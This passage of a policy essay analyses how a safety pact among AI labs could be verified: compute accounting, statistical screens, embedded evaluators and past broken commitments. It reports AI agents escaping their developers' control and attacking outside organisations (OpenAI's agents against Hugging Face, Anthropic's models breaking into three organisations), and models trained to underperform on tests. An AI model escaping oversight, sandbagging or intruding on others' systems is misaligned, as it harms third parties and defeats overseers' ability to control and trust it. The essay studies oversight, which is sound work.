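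Sudden jumps are easier to detect than small differences, but they too can occur without a lab breaking a pact. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them. The best fit treated reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, separately from other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. A screen for jumps would probably have flagged the labs that adopted this method, although they had broken no agreement.

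All these data also come from a period when labs wanted high scores. If a pact tied obligations to test results, a lab might prefer a low score on some tests and could train a model to underperform on tasks that resemble them. The public record would contain few examples of this.

### Which traces fit which breach

The four breaches in this table leave very different amounts of public evidence.

| Breach | What outsiders might notice | Innocent explanation |
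|---|---|---|
| Oversized training run | A model too capable for its declared compute; a large new site | Better data or algorithms; more customers |
| Continued work during a pause | Steady power use; a strong release soon after the pause | Serving customers; training finished before the pause |
| Secret internal use of a forbidden model | More products or papers without more staff | Better permitted tools; an old project finally paying off |
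| Skipped safety tests | Missing results; a public model that fails a test its developer claims it passed | Tests done but not published; a new way to provoke the failure |

Skipped safety tests are the easiest violations to detect. A pact can list the tests that every safety document must include, so that anyone can notice a missing one. Outsiders have already found some broken commitments by reading labs' documents. They can also repeat some tests on the public model, but a false result is harder to detect than a missing one. If a lab says its model failed to plan a cyberattack in 50 attempts, an outsider who gets the model to plan one may have used a better method or a later version. Tests of the most dangerous capabilities may also be impossible to repeat, because the public version refuses the requests.

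Outsiders usually get evidence of an oversized training run too late to prevent harm. Data center construction is visible early, but it only shows that a lab could carry out the run. Benchmark scores come after release, when the lab has already had months to use the model. To infer a breach, an outsider would have to combine an uncertain estimate of the lab's computing capacity, the unknown share of it used for the run, and a disputed conversion from compute to ability, with each step adding error.

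Power use would be good evidence of a broken pause only if the lab had promised to switch its machines off. Most pacts would let labs keep serving customers, and a lab could replace customer work with a forbidden training run at night without changing its total power use much. A pact could make power use more informative by requiring labs to reserve certain buildings for training and shut them down during the pause. Heat from the roof of one of those buildings in the second month would then be hard to explain.

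The public has almost nothing to measure when a lab uses a forbidden model secretly and internally. The lab might run it on a few thousand chips for its own researchers, without releasing it or publishing a benchmark score or safety document. OpenAI's November data, discussed below, included an internal model stronger than GPT-6.2. Outsiders could plot its performance only because OpenAI chose to publish its score.

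### What governments and inspectors can add

Governments can collect evidence that newspapers, researchers and rival labs can't. Wasil and colleagues list customs records, reports from banks and electricity-grid data obtained through espionage. Customs records might show that a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need. A determined buyer could try to avoid detection by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

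Secret intelligence is also awkward evidence for a pact because, as Baker and colleagues note, third parties find it hard to verify. An agency that had intercepted a lab's messages might tell the other members that the lab was cheating but refuse to explain how it knew. Those members would then have to decide whether to take an $11 billion bond on the word of one government, which might favour one of the labs.

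The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, compares satellite images with what states have told it and uses them to plan inspections. Public images could play the same role in a safety pact. If a lab declared 100,000 chips at a site but images showed enough cooling for 200,000, inspectors would know to visit that site first.

Inspectors can do much more than compare photographs if a lab admits them. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and verifiers check it, for example by rerunning parts of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

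This standard is hard to meet. A million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and the undeclared run in the example needs 278 million. If inspectors verify 95% of the hours, 438 million remain unexplained, which is enough to hide the run. At 97%, 263 million remain, slightly too few. Power meters would help check the totals, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to tell from power use alone what chips are doing when the operator wants to deceive inspectors. They expect better results if inspectors also get temporary access to the code.

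Another of their suggestions wouldn't require inspectors to look at the work. Training across many chips requires moving huge amounts of data between them, whereas answering a customer's question produces only a little text. Inspectors could therefore divide a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The site could still serve customers efficiently but couldn't easily join a large training run. This would suit a pause, since the lab would lose little of its ordinary business.

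Inspectors could start visiting known sites and counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart say most of the other mechanisms need years of research. Until that research has made substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip-based and device-based mechanisms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how extensive cooperative monitoring might have to be. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and, outside monitored facilities, any concentration of computing power greater than that of 16 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. A pact that capped training at 10²⁷ operations could allow much larger clusters outside monitored facilities.

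Outsiders can also gain access by working inside a company as embedded evaluators. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it falls short of Altman's promise of evaluators with employee-level access.

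The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These assessments concern whether models are safe and whether monitoring works. They wouldn't necessarily expose a second, undeclared run, because METR's work covers one run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

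### What OpenAI's perplexity data can and can't show

A pact could require every member to publish the same figures in the same form, rather than rely on traces that labs leave by accident. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed a common measure of progress. He included the company's internal results, although they would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

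The measure applies to a base model, which is a model after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. At this stage a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. To test it, researchers take a text that it hasn't seen, with N tokens, and record the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

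Lower loss means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. OpenAI's models began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. He expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

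He also wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has not set a first limit or a date, so the proposal does not yet contain a term that a lab could break.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on the same set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

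If a pact had limited automated AI research, this change of slope would have been an obvious reason to suspect OpenAI. But gw offers a mundane explanation that fits the public record, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw treats this as the explanation others should have to beat, without claiming it is certain. OpenAI gives a similar account, attributing the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and only partly to automation. Neither account rules out a breach, because even partial automation might exceed the pact's limit.

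The slope may also be less reliable than it looks. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

For a compute cap, the most serious gap is that published perplexity scores can miss everything a lab does after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledged, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its products improved enormously. In the running example, the lab spends its undeclared 4 × 10²⁶ operations on reinforcement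 learning, so its published log-perplexity could be accurate and still not reveal the breach.

OpenAI also acknowledges that labs use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that floor, small improvements in perplexity would correspond to larger gains in ability. A test precise enough to enforce a limit of 0.76 might therefore not be precise enough to enforce a later limit near the floor.

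### How a pact could get better disclosures

Microsoft soon showed that labs can produce comparable figures. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison worked because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said labs that divide text differently might have to report bits per byte instead.

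Differences in tokenization can have a large effect on log-perplexity, which is the loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 nats on the same 1,000 bytes of code. If one divides the code into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second model seems much better. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead, and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives both models a score of 0.29 bits per byte.

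Even with a common unit, a lab could mislead others by submitting an old model or leaving out its best one. A pact could reduce this problem by having an outside auditor test every model above a certain size, using secret text and replacing it regularly. Members would have to register a model when staff first used it for real work, rather than at release. A lab could still fail to register a model, but it would then have to hide it from the auditor as well as the public.

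The same return should cover computing power. Each month, a lab would declare its total chip-hours and how they were split between pretraining, later training, experiments and customers. Five labs would produce 60 returns a year, far fewer than the bids in a large procurement database but much more regular than announcements of new models. If the labs began reporting a year before any limit took effect, analysts would learn what ordinary variation looked like. Common definitions make departures easier to recognise, as the sugar refiners found.

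To hide a forbidden run, a lab would have to report its chip-hours as some other use. Suppose the lab normally spends 60% of its computing on customers, and the run takes 3% of the year's total. If the lab reported 63% for customers, an auditor could compare that figure with billing records and the amount of text the model had produced for customers. The lab might falsify those too, but more employees would then have to know or help.

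Readers need enough data to judge a developer's progress, but publishing all of it would reveal too much to competitors. METR was allowed to share very little of the data behind a chart of Anthropic's internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different trend lines, and one large jump followed by moderately faster progress fitted the points quite well. METR's assessment had argued only against a jump with no later acceleration. A pact could require the totals and the scores to be published with their margins of error, and let the auditor keep the details of individual runs.

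Some labs may also disclose nothing unless the law requires it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic might have trouble publishing its perplexity scores during the quiet period after its share offering, which he says lasts until 14 December. Investors could also ask why the figures weren't in its prospectus. If a rule required every lab to report on the same day, Anthropic's lawyers would at least not have to explain the timing.

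## How much a screen's flag proves, and what has to follow it

Suppose a safety pact has six member labs and its enforcers screen each one every quarter, which makes 24 checks a year. In any quarter, each lab has a 2% chance of being in breach. The screen flags 70% of labs in breach (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those that comply. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate them.

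In 1,000 such checks, 20 labs would be in breach and 980 would not. The screen would flag 14 defectors and 98 compliant labs, so the chance that a flagged lab has defected is

14 / (14 + 98) = 12.5%.

Over a year, the enforcers can expect about 2.4 false flags and 0.3 true ones. If a lab's quarterly results are independent, it has a 34% chance of being flagged at least once in a year even if it complies throughout. If a flag alone cost a lab its $11 billion bond, a compliant lab would expect to lose about $3.8 billion a year, and few labs would join on those terms.

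The flag is still a good reason to question one lab before the other five. It raises the estimated chance that the lab has defected from 2% to 12.5%, while a lab that passes the screen has only a 0.7% chance of being in breach.

Reducing false flags helps much more than catching more defectors. If the screen flagged only 1% of compliant labs, a flagged lab would have a 59% chance of having defected, and a false flag would occur about once every four years. If the screen instead caught every breach but still flagged 10% of compliant labs, that chance would be only 17%. However, if the stricter standard of evidence used to reduce false flags also cut the share of breaches caught from 70% to 30%, the 59% chance would fall to 38%.

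Another option is to run two different screens and act only when both flag the same lab. If their results are independent and each screen has the original error rates, a lab flagged by both has a 50% chance of having defected, but the pair would catch only 49% of breaches.

All these results depend on the base rate, which is the least certain of the numbers.

| Base rate per quarter | One flag, 10% false positives | One flag, 1% false positives | Two independent flags, 10% false positives each |
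|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 26% | 20% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 59% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 89% | 84% |

The base rate also depends on how well the pact deters cheating. If fear of the screen persuaded half of the would-be defectors to comply, the base rate would fall to 1%, and a single flag at the original error rates would mean only a 6.6% chance of defection. Most flags under a pact that deters cheating well will therefore be false alarms.

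### Why two signals may be worth little more than one

Signals from AI labs are seldom independent, because one innocent event can affect several signals. If a lab finds a better training method, its model may score higher than its declared computing power would suggest. The lab may also release the model early, attract customers and use more electricity to serve them. Screens based on scores, release dates and power use could then all flag the lab because of the same innocent discovery.

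If a compliant lab flagged by one screen has a 60% chance of being flagged by the other, rather than 10%, two flags mean only a 14% chance of defection, and the second screen has added almost nothing. Repeating one screen every quarter has the same weakness, because a lab with an unusual business may look odd every time.

Enforcers would do better to combine evidence from different sources. A discovery that improves a model's scores wouldn't make a cloud provider's invoices differ from the lab's declared chip-hours.

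### Few observations and no record of compliance

Six labs produce 24 quarterly results a year, too few to show whether a screen is reliable. If the true false positive rate were 10%, there would still be an 8% chance of a year without a false flag. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, analysts would need about 299 consecutive checks of compliant labs without a flag, which would take more than 12 years. By then, labs' models and chips would be very different.

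Large training runs are even rarer. If each lab did two a year, a screen for oversized runs would have a sample of 12, and those runs would differ in purpose, data and method.

The lack of a benchmark may be harder to overcome. A cartel screen detects departures from competition, which economists can study in thousands of markets. A pact screen has to detect one lab's return to competition while the others hold back. Labs have been racing for years, so analysts have plenty of data on unrestrained development but none on how a frontier lab behaves under a cap. Labs would still find better methods under a cap, and nobody knows how fast they would improve.

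Enforcers could compare each lab with the other five. But five labs give only a rough idea of normal variation, so the threshold for suspicion has to be higher. If results are normally distributed and the average and spread are known, a lab would have to be 2.3 standard deviations above the average for a 1% false positive rate. If analysts have to estimate both from five other labs, the threshold rises to about 4.1. A lab that exceeded its cap by 30% might fall well below that.

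The members could create a benchmark by admitting inspectors to every lab for the first two quarters. That would give 12 quarterly results for which inspectors had checked the lab's compliance. They could also stage breaches. In October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A pact could similarly ask a lab to hide a harmless training run from everyone but an auditor. But if analysts found seven of ten staged runs, the screen's true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

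### A defector who knows the test

Unlike cartel members, labs in a safety pact would probably help to write the screen used to monitor them. They would have to agree on what to report and how to count it, so each would know roughly what the analysts were looking for.

In the running example, the undeclared training run takes 278 million chip-hours out of 8.76 billion a year. If the lab does the run in one quarter, it uses about 13% of that quarter's computing, and a screen that flags any lab with more than 5% of its computing unexplained would catch it. If the lab spreads the run over a year, only about 3% is unexplained in each quarter, and the lab passes the screen.

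The screen would still help, because the lab would get its model months later and have to keep the secret for longer. But a flag would be weaker evidence: if informed defectors cut the screen's sensitivity from 70% to 20% and honest labs behaved as before, the chance that a flagged lab had defected would be only 4%. Enforcers could change the threshold at random and keep some tests secret, but the members would have to trust them not to choose tests that suited a favoured lab.

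### How screens and reports strengthen each other

A screen can encourage a lab to report itself by raising p, the chance of discovery without a confession. Earlier, the lone lab had a 10% chance of discovery and needed at least 30% before confessing made sense. If c is the chance that investigators prove a real breach after a flag, the new chance of discovery is

p = 1 − 0.9(1 − 0.7c).

If investigators prove half of the breaches that the screen flags, p is 0.415 and the lab should confess. If they prove only a fifth, p is about 0.23 and the lab should stay silent. Confessing becomes the better choice once c exceeds about 0.32, so a screen backed by weak investigators may produce no confessions.

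Even then, it could help if a few insiders also knew about the breach. The chance of exposure was 19% with ten informed employees and no screen, 23% with the weak investigators and no insiders, and 30% with both, just enough to reach the threshold.

The experiment with students in Rome suggests that screens may matter more for a lone defector than for a cartel. Audits added little deterrence once leniency had made the students fear betrayal by their partners, and a lab that defects alone has no partner who could betray it.

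Tips also narrow the investigators' search. An engineer might name the data centre and the week, so investigators don't have to search a year of records from six companies. A tip is more likely than a second screen to be independent of a flag, because the engineer has seen the work from inside.

Suppose a breach has a 30% chance of producing a detailed tip in a given quarter, and a compliant lab has a 1% chance of being falsely reported in one. The chance of defection is then 38% given a tip alone and 81% given a tip and a flag. The combination would be weaker evidence if the engineer who gave the tip had come forward only after hearing about the flag.

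Weak tips can cancel these gains by taking up investigators' time, as confessions do in Harrington and Chang's model of an overloaded cartel authority. A six-member pact would seldom get many confessions at once, but rivals and angry former employees could easily send it many accusations.

An office that can handle six inquiries a year could investigate all of the screen's flags, which number about 2.7. If 20 weak tips also arrive and the office picks cases at random, each flag has only a 26% chance of being investigated. Even if investigators can prove half of the real breaches they look into, p falls from 0.415 to about 0.18, and staying silent again becomes the lab's better choice.

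The office could use the screen to sort tips, as Brazil's competition authority did with complaints about petrol stations. A vague rumour might be only twice as likely to concern a guilty lab as an innocent one. Given such a rumour, the chance of defection is 22% if the screen has flagged the lab but about 1.3% if it hasn't, in which case the office can reasonably wait for more evidence. But a careful defector would pass the screen, so the office should follow up detailed tips even when the lab's figures look normal.

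### From a flag to a finding

The easiest response to a flag is a confidential letter asking the lab to explain it. An honest lab often can. It may have signed a large customer or counted a batch of chips twice. If 90% of honest labs but only half of guilty labs can give a convincing answer, an unconvincing answer raises the chance of defection from 12.5% to 42%.

Investigators would then ask for records such as invoices, job schedules and billing data. Suppose these records contradict the declarations of 60% of guilty labs and 5% of honest ones, whose bookkeeping may be poor. If a lab has already given a bad explanation, a contradiction raises the chance that it is guilty to about 90%. That would justify a full inspection, but not seizing an $11 billion bond, because about one in ten such findings would be wrong.

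The order of these steps affects how many defectors escape. If a convincing letter ends the inquiry, half the guilty labs escape immediately, and investigators prove at most 30% of the flagged breaches, slightly below the 32% needed to make a lab confess. If investigators request records after every flag, they can prove up to 60%, and p rises to about 0.48. They would make fewer than three such requests a year, which a small office could manage.

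Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate layer of verification that needs no new technology, but say their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. If each of five engineers independently has an 80% chance of lying convincingly about what a cluster did in March, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them fails. The chance is lower if the lab's lawyers have prepared them together, and close to zero if the lab chooses five people who know nothing about it.

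During an inspection, investigators could pick chips and hours at random from the past year and ask what each chip was doing. The hidden run takes about 3.2% of the chip-hours, so 100 random checks would have a 96% chance of landing on it at least once. But the lab could show false logs, and if inspectors recognised only one in five of them, the chance of catching the lab would fall to 47%. An honest lab with 1% of its records missing or wrong would also fail one check in 100 on average, so inspectors would have to follow up each failure before concluding anything.

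The volume of material is also a problem. The outside researchers who investigated July's attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A pact's inspectors would need more time, or at least records they could check quickly.

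### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

An evaluator already working inside the lab could start checking a flag the same day. How much they could do depends on the terms of access, which METR and the labs worked out in public during autumn 2026.

METR published its proposal in October. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three subjects: whether a developer's AI agents are misaligned, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much they are speeding up the development of better models. METR would ideally run independent experiments with the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what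 a company had withheld or redacted.

Anthropic accepted much of this a day later. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

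Not every evaluator gets these terms. NDTV describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are more limited, and critics say they fall short of the access Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's task.

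| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run; monitoring systems | One selected run for the first assessment | Its findings, after redactions |
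| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance | Its findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not defined | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

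Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and choose its experiments within the selected run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, Mother Jones reports. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not because the information would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

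According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

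The publication terms have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Under the November terms, Apollo can at least tell readers how redactions have affected its conclusions.

The labs have some reason to worry about leaks. NDTV reports that evidence about a model's risks can be valuable intellectual property. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An assessor that verified chip-hours for a pact would hold secrets from all six labs, which would make its computers an even more attractive target.

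### Whether checking a pact is part of their job

None of these evaluators is assigned to check whether a lab has kept an agreement with its rivals. They mostly examine models, runs and records that the lab has shown them. Baker and colleagues separate verifying that declared computing was what the developer claimed from verifying that there was no undeclared computing. OpenAI's assessors may help with the first, but the running example concerns the second. OpenAI's own records determine which reinforcement-learning run is the largest, for instance, so METR could see everything about that run and still miss a larger hidden one.

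An assessor might still learn about a hidden run by accident. For example, an OpenAI engineer who wasn't on the approved list might mention it to someone from Apollo at lunch. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before pursuing the subject, and might not have access to the records it needed to check the story. If OpenAI declined to confirm the run, Apollo could say so publicly, but a rival lab would struggle to claim a bond on that basis.

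METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because it has wider access and Anthropic can't veto its findings. METR has also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report, so a pact that limited such research could build on that work. A compute cap would require different evidence, such as complete records of chip-hours, and the published terms don't show whether METR can see those.

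A pact could add the missing task by contract. The evaluator would need read-only access to every cluster's records, the right to choose what to inspect and whom to interview in private, and permission to report a suspected breach to the pact office immediately. The report could remain confidential, so the lab would have less reason to demand redactions. The pact would also need someone permanently in place. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI lasts four months, and a lab could complete the hidden run in the example, which takes less than 12 days, after such an assignment ended.

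Combining this task with safety research makes the research harder, because engineers may speak openly to an evaluator who wants to understand why a model misbehaved but will be more careful if the same person can trigger an $11 billion penalty. It might therefore be better to send separate compliance inspectors and let the safety evaluators pass on only clear evidence of a breach.

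## How broken AI commitments have come to light so far

The labs have made very few joint commitments, so there is no known case of secret defection from a safety pact that could be used to test amnesty, rewards or screens. The closest substitutes are individual companies' promises to governments or the public, and incidents in which a company's AI agents escaped its control. These cases show who notices when a lab falls short, but not how often hidden breaches come to light, because most of the shortfalls were never hidden and the companies deny some of them.

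| Alleged shortfall | Promise or duty | Who exposed it | Delay | Company's position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | Seoul commitments on testing and transparency | Journalists, then campaigners and lawmakers | 9 days from release to Google's first public explanation, 22 to a report | It kept its commitments | A late report and a critical open letter |
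| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | Its own safety framework, binding under SB 53 | A watchdog that read the published documents | About a week | The safeguards weren't required | The state wouldn't say whether it was investigating |
| OpenAI gave evaluators less access than promised | Sam Altman's pledge | Readers of the published terms | 65 days from pledge to terms | This is only a first phase | Public criticism |
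| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Assurances that it isolated and monitored its tests | The victim | 5 days from the start of the attack to the victim's disclosure, 10 to OpenAI's | Every major lab has this problem | A lawsuit by California |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | The ordinary duty to keep tests away from other people's systems | Anthropic | About three months or more for the earliest | It had misconfigured the tests | Press coverage |

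### Google's missing safety report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations where appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

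Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro freely available on 25 March 2025 but published nothing about its safety tests. The campaign group PauseAI has compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company hadn't published a model card, the document in which it usually reports such tests, because it considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had violated the Seoul commitments and earlier promises to the White House. A week later Google published a six-page card that didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

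In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its word (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), focused on the promise to explain the role of governments. Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

Google told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report with the final version of the model. In an August email to TIME, a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered the question about governments five months after the model's release.

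In its conclusion, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks first, since Google said it had tested the model internally before release. The charge about government involvement is stronger, but the passages that PauseAI quotes don't set a deadline, so Google could argue that a late answer still counts.

Outsiders could see that a report was missing, but they probably would not have questioned a complete model card describing tests that Google had never run.

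### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 made it possible to accuse a lab of breaking the law by breaking its own safety plan. OpenAI faced an early accusation in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, over its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities.

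The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

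OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's defence is weaker because the clarification came out with the model. If a pact let each member interpret its terms on release day, the other labs would have trouble proving any breach that depended on wording.

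The other half of the dispute was whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't settle the question. Outside readers could compare the two documents as well as anyone, but they couldn't check the private tests and expert judgments behind OpenAI's answer.

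California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 mostly requires companies to choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it. The group later complained in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards that others use to judge them.

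### The pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements of 16 November gave them much narrower access, and Mother Jones reported a day later that many researchers had already objected. They could see the gap without an investigation because OpenAI and the assessors had published their terms.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work on frontier models, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Altman's pledge had no deadline, so it is fairer to call it unfulfilled than broken. The shortfall was also never secret, since OpenAI didn't claim that the assessors could see everything an employee could.

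OpenAI may have kept a weaker promise at the same time. According to ITPro, the company said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he takes the company's silence about Altman's pledge as a sign that it is retreating to the easier commitment. A lab with several overlapping promises can report truthfully on the one it has kept.

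Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also said they feared the company was backing away from embedded evaluation, according to NPR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When the November terms appeared, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He may know more than most critics about what evaluators need, but he may also judge the company harshly because it had just fired him.

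### Attacks that the labs found late

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its own part in it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and announced this the next day.

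California sued over the attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

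If that account is right, the attack wasn't defection, but the same failure would be a serious problem for a pact. A lab that misses an attack by hundreds of its own agents might also fail to notice them breaking a limit on automated research, and then declare in good faith that it had complied.

The state has also obtained information that victims and journalists didn't have. It says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A legal demand for records can reveal that a problem is larger than outsiders knew without giving investigators the evidence they need to understand it.

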